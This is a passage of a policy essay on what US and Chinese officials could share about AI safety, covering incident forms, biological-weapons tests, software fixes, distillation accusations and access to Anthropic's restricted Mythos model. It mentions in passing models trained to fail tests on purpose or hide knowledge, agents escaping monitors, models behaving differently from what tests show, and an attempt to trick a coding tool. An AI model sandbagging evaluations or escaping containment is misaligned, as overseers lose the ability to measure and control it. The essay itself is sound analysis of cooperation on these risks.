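RAND accepts that good Chinese researchers will find most of these methods anyway, but thinks a lead of even a few months could matter, particularly if progress speeds up. Progress has sped up since then, which strengthens RAND's point. But withholding a method also leaves Chinese systems less safe in the meantime. If a method does little except prevent accidents, that delay harms both countries, and it makes sense to share the method early. The leading country has more reason to wait if a method greatly improves performance. This choice no longer arises for human feedback, since researchers at Peking University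 published their own safety version of it in 2023.

Incident reporting has an added benefit for the United States, because American officials could learn from Chinese experience as well as offer their own. When RAND was writing, all three of China's regulations on AI systems already required some form of incident reporting.

### Three things a government might share

The same four risks lead to different conclusions about whether rivals could share a blank incident report form, a set of questions that tests what a model knows about biological weapons, and a fix for a software flaw that an AI system has found.

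| | Incident report form | Biological weapons test | Fix for a software flaw |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advances AI everywhere? | No | Slightly, if developers train for a high score | No |
| Helps the rival more? | No | Yes, if its own tests are worse | Only if it uses the software more |
| Exposes secrets? | Not while it is blank | Yes, the questions point to the hardest steps | Yes, it helps attackers find the flaw |
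| Allows sabotage? | Hardly, beyond quarrels over definitions | Yes, a partner could train a model to hide what it knows | Yes, until systems have the fix |
| Decision | Share now | Probably keep | Share once one's own important systems have it |

A shared incident report form might ask when an incident began, what the AI system reached, whether a person directed it, whether it is still running and who was harmed. The questions themselves contain no secrets, and each government would still decide how to answer them and which reports to send. Bucknall and colleagues think a shared definition of an incident would let national reporting systems work together, provided it also specified which incidents to report, in what detail and to whom.

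The two countries would probably argue over that definition. Beijing might want it to cover politically harmful output, and Washington might want it to cover the copying of American models. They could leave both out and start with systems that enter a foreign network without permission.

**The biological test** is much worse to share. A useful set of questions concentrates on the steps that stop most amateurs, so a would-be attacker could learn from it what to study. A rival's weapons scientists could use the scores to guide work on their own model. If the questions leaked, developers could train models on the answers or train them to fail on purpose, and neither country could then rely on the results.

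Governments could share the idea behind the test instead. In one design, two groups of volunteers without expertise plan a harmless task that resembles part of a weapon's production. One group uses only the internet, and the other also has the model. If the first group completes 7 of 20 steps on average and the second completes 12, the model has helped a good deal. Chinese biologists could write their own version from this description. The two governments could run such tests separately and tell each other what result would lead them to delay a release. They may also be able to run one side's questions on the other's model inside a sealed computing environment. Bucknall and colleagues mention early trials of this, though a government would need to be very confident in the seal before using it for weapons questions.

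**The fix** protects whoever installs it, and most countries use much of the same software. But attackers can work backwards from a fix to the flaw, so timing matters. Suppose 10,000 important American systems have the flaw, and the software's maker can quietly repair half of the remaining ones each week. After two weeks 2,500 are still open to attack, and after four weeks 625 are. If there is also a 10 per cent chance each week that someone else finds the flaw, perhaps with another AI model, the chance that someone has found it is 19 per cent after two weeks and 34 per cent after four.

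The first two weeks of silence protect 7,500 systems, and the next two protect only 1,875 more while the danger of discovery keeps growing. On these numbers, publishing after two or three weeks looks more sensible than waiting for the last few systems. Chinese users would receive the fix when everyone else did. An intelligence agency that wanted to exploit the flaw in China would object, but withholding the fix would leave its own country running the same weak software.

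If the flaw is in a Chinese product, Washington cannot simply wait, because only the Chinese company can repair it properly and American customers may need the repair too. Since September 2021, Chinese rules have required companies to report such flaws to the industry ministry within two days, so an American who warns the company should assume that the Chinese government will also find out. It would be safer to help American customers disconnect or protect the product before telling the company.

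### Export rules and company secrets

Even harmless cooperation can be illegal or commercially awkward. Under US export rules, an engineer in California who explains controlled technology to a Chinese colleague on a work visa has exported it to China. Lawyers call this a deemed export. Published information and basic research meant for publication are generally exempt.

The Commerce Department's June 2026 order on Anthropic's newest models applied to foreign nationals "whether inside or outside the United States", according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026). It covered the company's own foreign employees, as Gizmodo's *Cybersecurity Experts Are Baffled by Trump's Ban of Anthropic's New AI Models* (2026) reported, and Anthropic complied by switching off the models for everyone. A laboratory that has faced such an order will want legal advice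 before its staff discuss containment failures with people from Beijing. Chinese engineers could face a similar problem under Beijing's proposed export controls.

Companies also have secrets to protect from competitors in their own country. To explain why a monitoring system missed an escaped agent, a developer might have to reveal how it trains its agents and what the monitor cannot detect. An American developer would hesitate to share that with another American company, let alone a Chinese one. Standards can reduce the need to share such secrets by specifying a result and letting each company choose its method. Bucknall and colleagues cite the international standards for encryption equipment, which countries wrote together while keeping their own secure versions private. A standard for guarding model weights could work the same way, and might let an outside inspector confirm that the protection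 was adequate without seeing the weights.

### The distillation dispute

Distillation, or training one model on another's answers, is an ordinary technique when the developer owns both models or has permission. In February 2026 OpenAI, Google and Anthropic each said that outsiders had distilled their models without permission. According to Lawfare, Anthropic counted 16 million exchanges with Chinese laboratories through 24,000 fraudulent accounts. In an April memo, the White House called the campaigns "industrial-scale" (Axios, *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets*, 2026).

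The most detailed accusation came on 8 September in *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026), an advisory from three US security agencies, the NSA, CISA and FBI. It names DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI, and calls distillation the core of their strategy. It says they reached American models through resellers known as "transfer stations", which hid where the requests came from. It also says that Moonshot AI used a significant amount of data from Claude Fable 5 to train its Kimi K3, and that MiniMax tried to trick an American coding tool into treating itself as a MiniMax product.

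China's commerce ministry answered the next day that the accusations were groundless and had no legal basis. Xinhua's *China firmly opposes U.S. groundless allegations on Chinese AI firms* (2026) quotes a spokesperson who described distillation as common practice and said some American companies had disclosed distilling Chinese models. The ministry threatened countermeasures if Washington acted against Chinese companies, but repeated that it was willing to hold talks on AI.

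The ministry mainly defended distillation rather than denying that the six companies did it, so the dispute is at least partly about whether the practice is wrong. Some dates in the American advisory cannot be right. The agencies say that by mid-2025 DeepSeek had used GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, among others, to train its R1 and V3 models, but R1 came out in January 2025, GPT-5 in August and Sonnet 4.5 in September. DeepSeek may have used the newer models for later versions of V3. The error does not refute the rest of the advisory, and the companies' own counts are further evidence of distillation.

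The accusations make safety cooperation politically harder. The chief executive and chief scientist of Z.AI, formerly Zhipu, signed statements at the scientists' dialogues, and a co-founder of StepFun signed another. An American executive who sends staff to the next meeting may have to explain why they are helping companies that the FBI has accused of stealing. Just Security also argues that extracted abilities could flow to China's armed forces and intelligence services.

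Yet large-scale distillation also weakens one objection to sharing. If Chinese companies can already put millions of questions to the best American models, a common incident form or a description of a testing procedure adds very little to what they can learn. This argument does not apply to joint tests that give a partner special access to a model, because the resellers cannot provide that access.

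China has grounds for suspicion as well. The agencies advise American companies to subtly alter their models' answers when they suspect distillation, so that the copied data is worth less. A Chinese laboratory offered American safety data could reasonably wonder whether someone had altered that too. Both sides would have more reason to trust material they can inspect line by line, such as a short protocol or open source code.

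### Restricted models and Chinese defenders

Nobody has publicly reported that a Chinese organisation has had authorised access to Mythos for defence. Anthropic immediately refused a Chinese think tank's request for access, according to a New York Times report cited in The European Conservative's *Anthropic Rejects Chinese Access to Restricted "Mythos" AI Model*. MacCarthy and Schonander report that by July, Anthropic's programme for defenders had grown to 150 organisations in 15 countries, none of them Chinese.

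Two weeks after the June order, Washington let Anthropic supply Mythos 5 to some "trusted" American companies, according to the South China Morning Post's *US eases ban on AI model Mythos feared to aid cyberattacks* (2026). Washington later lifted the controls on Fable 5, but in July it was still limiting Mythos 5 to approved users in the United States. If the September advisory is right about Moonshot AI, at least one Chinese company got access to Fable 5 without permission.

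This restriction worries Chinese officials. *China is quietly anxious about Anthropic's Mythos* (Stan, 2026) describes private fear of a closed model that China cannot use. In September the minister of state security, Chen Yixin, named Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber as signs of a "disruptive upgrade" in hacking, but did not allege that anyone had used them against China, according to *China spy chief points at US AI models in cyber threat warning* (Martin, 2026). Chinese companies are also building substitutes. *Asian AI startups launch Mythos-like models as Anthropic's export ban drags on* (Constantin, 2026) reports that by late June the Beijing company 360 Security had launched a model it presented as an alternative.

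Refusing China access to Mythos was reasonable, since Chinese attackers could also use the model, but refusing to share its results would be harder to justify. Anthropic can run Mythos on widely used open-source software and publish the fixes, which Chinese hospitals and power companies can install without access to the model. This would not help with software made and used only in China, which 360 Security or another Chinese company would have to examine.

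### Publishing for everyone

A developer that publishes a safety method does not need to choose a partner, negotiate or decide whether Beijing is trustworthy. The exemption for published information removes much of the legal difficulty, but a company would still have duties under an order like the one in June. Outsiders can check open code for back doors. Published work also reaches Chinese companies, judging by the documents Siddiqui and colleagues read. A Tencent report, for example, refers to the tests American developers run for dangerous abilities.

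The same openness limits what a developer can publish. A terrorist can read whatever a Chinese engineer can read, and nobody can withdraw a paper once others have copied it. That rules out publishing the biological test and most details of new hacking techniques. Publication also cannot transfer tacit knowledge, such as which of a containment system's alarms its engineers learned to ignore. Ding argues that people pass on such knowledge only by working together.

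Publishing a method also does not ensure that a rival will use it. In a joint project, American researchers would learn whether Chinese laboratories had adopted a method and where it failed, but they may hear nothing if they only publish it. This matters less for a method that is plainly in the user's own interest, such as a better way to stop a runaway agent. A paper on a method that is burdensome to adopt may go unread.

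Methods for monitoring and containing AI agents look like the best candidates for early publication. Bucknall and colleagues think that testing a control system raises fewer problems than testing the model inside it, because the test measures whether the controls work rather than how capable the model is. Developers would have to leave out weaknesses they had not yet fixed. Since the escapes of 2026, every laboratory that trains agents has had a reason to study what they publish.

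### Proposals from 2026

In July, MacCarthy and Schonander made the most developed case for sharing. They want technical experts from both governments to meet regularly and compare how they test models and reduce risks, including how they keep models in safe environments. Neither side would make its precautions depend on the other's, so the talks could continue even if one side shared less than the other hoped. Their proposal goes well beyond RAND's list and resembles the comparison of testing practices that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent expects from the official dialogue.

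Their list of subjects is harder to handle than their format. It includes cyberattacks and biological weapons, where the tests are most sensitive, and alignment, the effort to make models do what people intend, where spillover is often greatest. The experts could still compare how they organise a test, who reviews the results and what they do after a failure, without sharing the test questions or training methods.

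Others think such talks should aim for more. Chris McGuire, a former Biden administration official, wants agreements that would constrain China's AI development and modestly constrain America's. Paul Triolo, an industry analyst, wants the governments to agree on red lines for issues such as cyber operations and model theft. MacCarthy and Schonander consider both proposals too ambitious for now. George Chen of The Asia Group told Lim and Kok that distillation itself could come up at a later meeting.

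By contrast, a joint congressional report published on 20 November (House Homeland Security Committee, 2026) treats Chinese AI mainly as a threat. It finds that much of China's apparent progress rests on abilities taken from American models, and recommends that Washington penalize those who extract them. It also warns that Chinese models may behave differently in ways that ordinary tests miss. Anyone who accepts these findings will think that helping Chinese developers, even with safety, rewards theft.

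But the committee also found that businesses across the American economy already use Chinese open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. MacCarthy and Schonander consider securing such models an unsolved problem that would benefit from joint work. The committee would rather have the United States build an alternative. Its chairmen compare the Chinese models to Huawei's telecommunications equipment, which took years and billions of dollars to remove. If replacing the models takes nearly as long, American companies will depend on the models' safety in the meantime, and the US government will have a selfish reason to want Chinese developers to know how to make them safer.
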